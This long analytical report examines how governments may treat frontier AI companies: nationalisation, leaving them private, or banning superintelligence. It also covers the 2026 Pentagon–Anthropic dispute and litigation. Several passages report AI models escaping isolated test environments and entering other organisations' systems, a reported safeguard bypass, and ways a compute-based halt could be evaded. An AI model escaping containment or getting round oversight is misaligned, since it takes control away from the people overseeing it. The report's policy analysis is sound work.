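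Thierer argues that private money and rivalry between firms built the American lead over China, and that central direction would erode it. Aschenbrenner also starts from competition with China but reaches the opposite conclusion, partly because he worries about the theft of model weights. Competition between the two countries is therefore not enough to predict which policy a government will choose.

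His last argument concerns free speech. Officials with a stake in a model could press the company to change what the model tells people. He says that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. That threat relied on licensing power, so the example applies as much to the steering that Cheng and Katzke expect as to public ownership.

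All of this explains why a government should hold back, but doesn't show that it will. The best evidence that it will is Trump's conduct. He opposes AI regulation, arguing that it would help China, and The National reports that he has called anxiety about AI a "hoax". But in an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and about 73 per cent of voters told Quinnipiac University that they opposed data centres in their communities. The second poll is weaker evidence that people want to control AI itself, because they can object to a data centre for its effect on their electricity bills.

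### Power that is costly to use

Even a government that wants to intervene may find that each option damages something else it cares about. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this argument in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026). He was responding to a government order in June that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for all customers to comply. Someone had reportedly shown how to get around a model's safeguards, and Cowen thought the reports were probably true.

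Cowen listed six constraints on the government, beginning with money. Washington needs the main companies to stay in business and wants their share sales to go reasonably well, but a ban on foreigners would lose them customers and many of their best researchers. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who says delay is expensive because a frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and because companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. Companies could therefore survive a short ban, but a long one would be very costly. By 19 November, when Zvi noted that Anthropic was selling shares to the public, the company had also released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

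Cowen also doubted that the government could enforce a rule based on citizenship, because foreigners can hire an American or fake their papers. The response to the June order partly supports his view. The government had ordered a selective ban, but Anthropic immediately shut out all users instead of trying to sort them by nationality.

Three of his constraints concern other countries. The United States has to stay ahead of China. Chinese and open-source models keep improving, so a ban on an American model gains less and less time. The United States also wants to use access to American models in its foreign policy, which requires letting some foreigners use them. These are good reasons not to keep a model off the market for long. They apply much less to rules about how a company guards its weights, since those rules can leave paying customers unaffected.

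Cowen also claims that the government could not nationalise the companies and run them effectively, but he gives no argument for this. The risk that researchers would leave supports his claim for now, but it would matter less if AI learned to do their work.

He guessed that the government would strengthen some of its own systems and then allow the model back, perhaps with more safeguards. He expected the episode to repeat, with the companies and the government in a weaker position each time. The arrival of Fable 5.2 fits his view that such bans do not last, but it doesn't show which constraint mattered most, and one episode isn't enough to establish that the pattern will repeat.

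### When a government can no longer stop AI

Thierer and Cowen both assume that the government could stop the companies if it accepted the downsides. Peter Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks in *The Closing Window* how long that will remain true. He wants governments to preserve the option of a halt, and he uses other people's research, without collecting data of his own, to work out how they could lose it.

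Under the halt he has in mind, governments would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation. They would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and verify that other countries were doing the same. The plan focuses on training because it is hard to hide. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run it afterwards.

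The plan fails if too many chips end up where nobody can find them, though any figure for "too many" is a guess. Smuggling, small buyers and secret military sites all add to the hidden stock. Barnett cites data showing that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. New chips are easier to track because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Barnett calls a method of making chips without such factories speculative and unlikely in the near term.

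Developers might also spread a single training run across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for doing this, but whether anyone could train a catastrophically dangerous model this way is conjecture. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise its traffic.

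Research also reduces the computing anyone needs to train a model of a given ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and inspectors overlook clusters of 100. Someone could train it in secret once methods had improved a thousandfold. If efficiency grows by a factor *r* each year, that takes log 1,000 / log *r* years, which is a little over six years for *r* = 3 and about 20 months for *r* = 60. Barnett has better data for this mechanism than for most of the others, but the estimates vary too widely to show whether governments have ample time or almost none. The calculation also assumes that the efficiency gains apply to whatever makes a model dangerous.

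Barnett rates this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people do not forget a published method. Governments had the same difficulty with encryption. Governments could restrict further research, and he suggests regular interviews with the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier.

Interviews would achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves. Companies say openly that they are working towards this, but there are only forecasts of when they will succeed and how dangerous the next models would be. A single such model could defeat the plan. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. No one yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett also considers the future possibility of models that spread from server to server without human help.

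Economic dependence would make a halt politically difficult even if it remained technically possible. The more firms, armies and households rely on AI, the more they lose when it stops improving, and investors have paid for data centres expecting further progress. Barnett does not measure this dependence, and he accepts that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI. The Nvidia affair provides some evidence of it. Business Standard reports that the S&P 500 index rose about 4.7 per cent on the day Huang returned, and that by some estimates investors and technology companies could put as much as $10.3 trillion into AI between 2025 and 2032. Polls show little sign that the public is similarly attached to AI, so for now the dependence is mostly financial.

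Barnett admits that none of these trends has a clear point of no return, and he takes that as a reason to act early. It also means that nobody can say with confidence how much time is left.

Barnett's argument only partly supports the private-ownership view, because it concerns a halt that covers every major power and that rivals can verify. A government unable to organise such a halt could still close or seize a company on its own territory, as the speed of the June order suggests. If small groups could train dangerous models on hidden chips, governments would have failed to stop AI, but today's large companies would also have lost their special position.

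### What would count against these forecasts

Cheng and Katzke would be wrong if the US government took over a frontier developer without first trying inspectors, licences and contracts, or took one over after those measures had worked. They would also be wrong if AI seriously damaged national security and Washington still imposed nothing binding, because they expect national security concerns to lead to more government control.

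The forecast that the government will leave companies alone faces an early test. The Democrats retake Congress in 2027 and argue that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). A law requiring licences for frontier training, or a public stake with real voting power, would count heavily against the forecast. If such a law failed, that would be weaker evidence for the forecast, since Trump could veto a bill that most of Congress wanted. Cowen's narrower claim would be less plausible if the government kept a leading model off the market for many months while its maker stayed solvent and the United States stayed ahead of China.

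Barnett's fear would look less urgent if training stopped getting cheaper so quickly, if training across scattered clusters remained far less effective than in one data centre, or if governments could find most smuggled chips. A working agreement between the United States and China, with inspections that both trusted, would show that there was still time to act. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today, but he points out that Washington and Moscow agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite deep distrust.

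## The view that governments will prohibit what they cannot control

In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), an essay against racing China to build superintelligence, Max Tegmark argues that a halt to the most dangerous AI work could start before rival governments agree on inspections. He expects the American and Chinese governments each to forbid superintelligence at home because they want to stay in power. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

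### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He expects it to become far more capable than people, so he treats AGI and superintelligence as a single problem. His argument requires only that AGI come before a way to control it, whatever the date. Within five years, forecasts of AGI had moved from decades away to as early as 2027. Safety work at the companies mostly trained models not to say harmful things, which may leave a model's goals unchanged.

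Tegmark also cited a calculation in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from late 2025. He and three students had examined what he called the most popular plan for controlling a superintelligence, in which people supervise it through a chain of AI systems, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one. They found that the plan failed 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. His opponent Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. This disagreement weakens Tegmark's forecast even if he is right about the danger, because a government can always find a qualified adviser who thinks the risk is small.

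Tegmark argues that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it. He told CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to hand its power to a machine, and that China would have this reason to hold back "even if the U.S. didn't exist". Ben Thompson also starts from the premise that a state will not tolerate a rival, but he assumes that the AI's owner can control it, so the government only has to control the owner. If Tegmark is right, taking over the company would be useless, and the government would have to forbid the work in its own laboratories too.

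He imagines national safety standards like those for medicines. Companies could sell "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach particular goals. They couldn't sell AGI until its maker had shown with numbers that people could control it. The standards would also cover development, because uncontrollable AGI could do harm before anyone sold it.

In Tegmark's scenario, a treaty comes last. Once the US and Chinese governments had protected themselves, they would worry about North Korea or somebody else building AGI and would press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024). This order avoids the commitment problem at first, because neither government has to rely on the other's promise. So far, events have followed a different order. The two presidents agreed in May 2026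 to set up a dialogue on AI, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, but neither government has banned superintelligence at home.

### Arms races and suicide races

Tegmark wrote the essay to oppose a strategy called the "entente". He says Dario Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, use that name for it. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals stopped competing and accepted the same bargain. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage that democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

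Tegmark replies that China would almost certainly race too, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race because both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

In the debate with Ball, he distinguished between two races. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which countries can win with AI that they control, and he is happy for them to run it. The other, the suicide race, is to release superintelligence before anybody can control it. On this view, a government can compete hard with China and still ban superintelligence, which should make it easier to persuade officials who worry about China to support a ban.

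It is hard to know when an AI system has stopped being a tool. Readers of the essay complained that Tegmark had defined tool AI as AI that we can control, which assumes an answer to the question under dispute. One added that a perfectly obedient assistant could help its user build a disobedient system. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants, so his prohibition would also cover some products that people already want.

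### Musk's warning in Beijing

Tegmark supports his claim about China with a story he heard from Elon Musk. In the version Tegmark gave CNBC, Musk met senior Chinese officials in early 2023 and told them that if China built a superintelligence, it would take control of the country from the Communist Party. Some of them had not thought of this, and less than a month later China issued its first AI regulations.

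The dates do not fit, because China drafted its rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, before Musk visited. Its internet regulator published the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023). Musk arrived at the end of May, seven weeks after the draft was published, and his last day in China was 1 June, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023). The final rules came out in July, about six weeks after he left. Chinese regulation had begun even before the draft, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, traces official concern about deepfakes, and stopgap measures against them, to 2017–2020.

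In Musk's own first account, the information also went from Chinese officials to him. AFP's *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023) reports him saying, days after the trip, that they had told him of their plans to regulate. Goldkorn (2023), in *Editor's note for June 6, 2023*, thought Musk was unaware that draft rules already existed, and suspected that officials had charmed him by seeming to share their thinking with him. By July, according to TechSpot, Musk was saying that his warning had "resonated" and that China was acting on regulation. He admitted having "some vested interests in China", where Tesla has a large factory.

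Musk probably gave the warning, since he described it publicly within weeks, and it may have impressed the people who heard it. But it cannot have prompted rules that were already in draft. Those rules also covered services offered to the public and dealt with issues like data protection and discrimination, which have little to do with a machine seizing power.

Later evidence about Chinese leaders is mixed. American officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 found that the Chinese side dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That July, the Party called for systems to oversee AI safety in a major document. A second study from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described this as potentially significant but found the leadership acutely concerned about falling further behind the United States. In a discussion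 that DMMF started on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant who had spent almost a decade in China argued that the country gives up nothing by professing restraint, because it is too far behind to build AGI anyway. If so, its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if it caught up.

### Would leaders who want control ban superintelligence?

Leaders might expect to keep control of the system. Tegmark says that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could take over but predict that they will not lose control. A government equally confident in its laboratories might even want to study a dangerous system to learn what its rivals would soon have. One reader of the essay pointed out that evidence of danger gives such a government a reason to spend more on racing, unless it also fears that the system would escape the laboratory. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told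 CNBC that similar predictions about the internet and the Party's fear for its rule had all proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do at home.

Tegmark answers that nobody should trust a control plan without a quantified estimate of its risk, which regulators already require for aircraft and nuclear reactors. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that leaders will be cautious. Recent accidents may do more to persuade them. During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computers, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). On Democracy Now!, Tegmark called OpenAI's runaway agent a "canary in the coal mine". But these accidents led Washington only to the voluntary accord of September.

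Leaders might also see the danger too late. Tegmark concedes that neither leadership has fully understood the stakes, which he blames on a well-funded campaign to play down the risk, like those once run by tobacco companies. His forecast therefore depends on how fast they learn. Ball is less worried because he thinks that if a company's model seemed able to overthrow the government, the company would withhold it and call the authorities. Tegmark replies that the makers of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug, did not know it would cause severe birth defects. A company could do what Ball expects only if it recognised the danger before the model acted.

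The third possibility is that leaders see the danger and race anyway, because they fear a rival's victory more. This can be rational. Suppose, for example, that a president values a controlled American superintelligence at +50, a controlled Chinese one at −50, an uncontrolled one built by either country at −100, and a world without superintelligence at 0. Suppose also that whoever builds one has a 50 per cent chance of losing control of it.

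- If China stops, building is worth half of +50 plus half of −100, which is −25. The president should stop too.
- If China builds regardless, staying out is worth half of −50 plus half of −100, which is −75. Racing with an even chance of coming first is worth −50, because the two controlled outcomes cancel out and only the risk of escape remains. The president should race.
- If racing makes both sides so careless that the risk of losing control rises to 80 per cent, racing is worth −80, and staying out is better again.

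So a suicide race does not automatically give each side a reason to stop. That depends largely on whether the rival would stop too and how much racing adds to the danger. Tegmark asserts that both sides would cut corners but does not estimate by how much. Some officials also seem to consider losing the race almost as bad as disaster. *MAD problem* reports that the US treasury secretary said in April that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over".

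Tegmark replies that no country wins by building something that removes its own government. This argument holds if loss of control is close to certain. But a leader who thinks it only likely could ban superintelligence in consumer products while secretly pursuing it for the army, as another reader of the essay warned. A rival that suspected this would have less reason to stop.

### What a prohibition would contain

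Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett among them, have drafted a treaty that relies much less on self-restraint. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that enforces a pause on everyone, governed by a council whose only members at first would be those two countries.

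The main rule limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model:

| Computing operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |

The limit is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public when the limit was proposed, exceeded it fourfold, taking about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could have a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the larger sites until engineers developed reliable ways to check chips automatically.

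Barnett's worry about more efficient training applies here too. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could after four years produce a model that would take about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. They would therefore also forbid research that makes general AI more capable, but allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. If a country defied the coalition, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its project by other means.

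The halt might last decades. Before lifting it, governments might wait for safety researchers to build a record over years of solving the problem of control. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would go without useful AI in the meantime, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and computers. They think the present course is worse, because it could give perhaps one to ten people control of superintelligence.

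Ball also fears tyranny, but he expects a ban to make it more likely. He argues that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and that under a ban only an approved group could do so, giving that group a monopoly. The draft partly supports his argument, since one possible condition for ending the halt is a single development project under global monitoring. In that case, the ban would end in something close to a joint takeover by several governments.

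As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues did not think either government was worried enough to sign. They propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence and expanding the agreement as concern grows.

### Calls for a ban in Congress

The main legislative proposal for a ban in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced in September 2026. In June, Sanders had proposed that the public should own half of each large AI company. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Offenders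 could face 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company that broke the law.

The bill also follows Tegmark's sequence, since the ban at home would not depend on other countries acting first. Under the bill, US policy would be to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That spring, Tegmark had joined two Chinese experts on a panel about the risks of AI that Sanders held on Capitol Hill, according to Pekingnology.

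Ball had predicted that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want, and the bill has this problem. MeriTalk, citing a summary of the bill, reports that the term includes AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Ball expects that by about 2030 a system will surpass everyone at mathematics, law and programming without threatening anybody, and this definition could make it illegal. Tegmark would avoid the need for a definition by listing unacceptable harms and making companies prove that their systems will not cause them. Ball doubts that this would work for a technology with so many uses. He expects groups with something to lose, such as workers whose jobs AI could replace, to use the regulator to block the technology.

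The calls grew more urgent in November, after Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to do the same. Such a bill had little chance under Republican control. The new majority improves its odds, but Trump could still veto it.

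These calls only modestly support Tegmark's forecast. He predicts that rulers will ban superintelligence to keep their own power, whereas Sanders and Ansari argue mostly from public safety and distrust of the companies. A better example is Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition in October 2025. Tegmark says Mullen signed because he saw loss of control as a threat to national security. But Mullen has retired, and the forecast depends on people in office reaching the same conclusion.

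### Where the three views part

Those who expect a takeover, continued private ownership or a ban disagree on four questions. The first is whether leaders will see the threat in time. Thompson's and Tegmark's forecasts require it, while Cheng and Katzke expect officials to need years. The second is whether leaders can act once they see it. Aschenbrenner thinks they can move very fast, Cowen doubts that they can afford to, and Barnett fears that they will soon be unable to. The third is whether rivalry between countries will lead governments to control the companies more or less. Aschenbrenner expects competition with China to bring AI under state control, Thierer sees it as a reason to leave companies free, and Tegmark thinks leaders who understood the race would stop it. The fourth is whether governments can trust each other's promises of restraint. Tegmark's national bans could begin without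 such trust, but Scher and colleagues insist on inspections because they expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips.

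## How the United States has treated its AI companies

The second Trump administration provides the best evidence so far of what a government does when AI alarms it. It began by removing rules. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. That order had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and share their safety test results. Three days later, Trump signed an order that made American dominance in AI the goal and directed agencies to look for Biden-era measures that stood in the way.

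The end of Biden's executive order on AI mattered mainly because the government gave up a legal right to early notice of new models. After that, officials depended more on what companies chose to tell them, and when something worried them, they used laws that Congress had written for other purposes. The order was less than fifteen months old, so ending it hardly counts as reversing a settled policy.

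### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down, and relies mostly on undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The contract terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not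 technically enforce these limits or see what the department asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its contracts for AI services, not only Anthropic's. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law did not address what AI makes possible and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

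The department was mainly concerned about who would control military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Anthropic may have meant the offer of exceptions as a concession, but few commanders would want to call a supplier during a battle. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later said, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, that operational control belongs to the president and Michael's department, "not a tech company".

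On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

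Trump posted a directive on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others began cancelling contracts or blocking access within days.

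The formal justification came afterwards. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael also sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

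Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The California court thought the threat undermined the designation, because it is odd to exclude a company as a danger to national security if it is also essential to national security. The two ideas aren't fully contradictory, since a supplier can be both valuable and unreliable. But coercion has limits, because compelling Anthropic to produce a different Claude would have required its researchers to cooperate. Excluding the company required only that agencies and contractors obey.

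### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic did better in California, where district judge Rita Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that restored the situation before Trump's directive. She left the department free to stop using Claude and change suppliers. That freedom was central to her reasoning, because officials who worried about the chain of command could, she wrote, simply stop using the product. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

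Lin permanently blocked the designation on 27 August. By then, the government had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. She rejected one of the company's broader claims, which concerned the separation of powers.

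The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing seemed to accept that AI's unpredictability could itself justify the department's caution. The court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September.

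The rulings rest on different statutes, but they also give different accounts of why the government acted:

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason for the government's action | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
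| Outcome | Designation blocked | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts upheld |

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. The majority pointed to Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and to evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. It reasoned that a model that refused to cooperate in combat could cost lives, and that the 2018 law did not require the supplier to have a hostile motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the government also had to show malice under this law. The department had also skipped required procedures before excluding the company, but the majority considered that mistake harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion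 Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The California finding of retaliation is persuasive about the sweeping measures of 27 February. Trump and Hegseth denounced the company's politics in posts, and a ban on unrelated business does not make a weapon more reliable. The Washington ruling is more persuasive on the narrower question of what the military should have to buy. It could also have larger consequences for the industry, because the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company has no access to the model after delivery. By that reasoning, how a company trains its model is a proper concern of the state, and officials who wanted control over training as well as contracts could build on the ruling.

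The case remains open. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

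During the litigation, other officials sought Anthropic's newest technology. The company announced a model called Mythos on 7 April, after briefing several agencies about the model's ability to find security flaws in software. Amodei met senior White House officials ten days later. According to news reports in the California court's record, the National Security Agency and NASA began to use Mythos around the same time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an anonymous repost of news coverage, quotes Michael calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May and insisting on 20 November that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk. His department would not buy from Anthropic on the company's terms, but other parts of the government treated Mythos's capability as a reason to work with the company.

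### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an order barring foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from that model and Mythos 5, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) of the Anadolu Agency. Anthropic described it as an order to suspend access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what the episode means for other countries, describes it as a requirement to obtain licences from the Commerce Department. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company that needs a licence has to suspend access until it gets one.

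Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality, DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Its other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

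The letter cited national security authorities but did not detail the specific concern. Anthropic said officials believed someone had found a way round Fable 5's safety controls, and that the officials had described the problem only verbally. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the order to a broader fear about releasing such a capable system to the public. A preview of Anthropic's most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and a model with that skill is much more dangerous if its safeguards fail.

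Anthropic said it would obey but thought the order was based on a misunderstanding. It said the flaws it had been shown were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could do the same things. It had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI safety institute and others, and nobody had found a complete bypass. It doubted that any developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to such attacks. It argued that if one limited weakness were enough to withdraw a model, companies would have to stop releasing frontier models.

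The last argument is strong against a permanent rule but weaker against a short suspension. Officials who hear of a flaw three days after launch can't immediately tell how serious it is, and a pause gives them time to find out. The company also had a financial interest in calling the problem minor. But a licence rule based on nationality was poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could exploit a faulty safeguard as easily as a foreign one. The order also shut out foreign employees who might have helped to repair the safeguard.

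The mismatch probably came from the law that officials used. Export controls let the Commerce Department act without a court or a vote in Congress, but they regulate what reaches foreigners. The deemed export rule developed around people who receive technology or source code, whereas someone who uses a model through Anthropic's servers receives its answers, not its weights. Requiring a licence for that access gave the government a way to recall an AI product, although Congress had not designed the law for recalls.

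Access returned about 18 days after the order, around the end of June. During that month the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to the title of a note from the law firm Mayer Brown, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. This let the government readmit chosen customers without lifting the restriction for everyone. The order lasted less than three weeks and was never a settled rule, so a rival state could learn little about American promises from its removal. But the order did show foreign customers how quickly they could lose a service they had come to depend on.

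The government was also developing a more regular process. Nextgov, DiMolfetta's outlet, reported that Trump had signed an executive order on the review of AI models earlier in June, after postponing it in May. The order did not spare Anthropic the shutdown. The company's account of its joint testing suggests that a review may not be enough. Even after extensive government tests, a model can alarm officials within days of its release, because many more people are then trying to break it.

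### From the summer's incidents to the White House accord

The next scare came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment the company believed was isolated and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Meta reported its own incident in August. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the popular description of the OpenAI models as rogue. They blame the people who reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. They add that governments were concentrating on the terms of public release, while this failure occurred in how a company ran its models. Neither an export licence nor a ban on foreign customers would have prevented it.

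The accord that Trump and the company heads signed on 29 September addressed the problem more directly. The companies promised strong internal controls over their models' capabilities, in-house teams to run those controls, an independent committee to oversee the teams, and cooperation with independent outside auditors, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and praised self-regulation. He did not share the companies' fears about losing control of AI, and he said that nobody could slow its development.

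No statute backs the accord, so nobody can enforce it in court, and each company hires its own auditor. Companies also hire the auditors of their financial accounts, which often works, but the law punishes executives who mislead investors, and a public body inspects those auditors. The AI accord has neither safeguard. Its force is political, because all the signatories want to stay on good terms with a president who had already banned one of them from federal work and could do the same to others.

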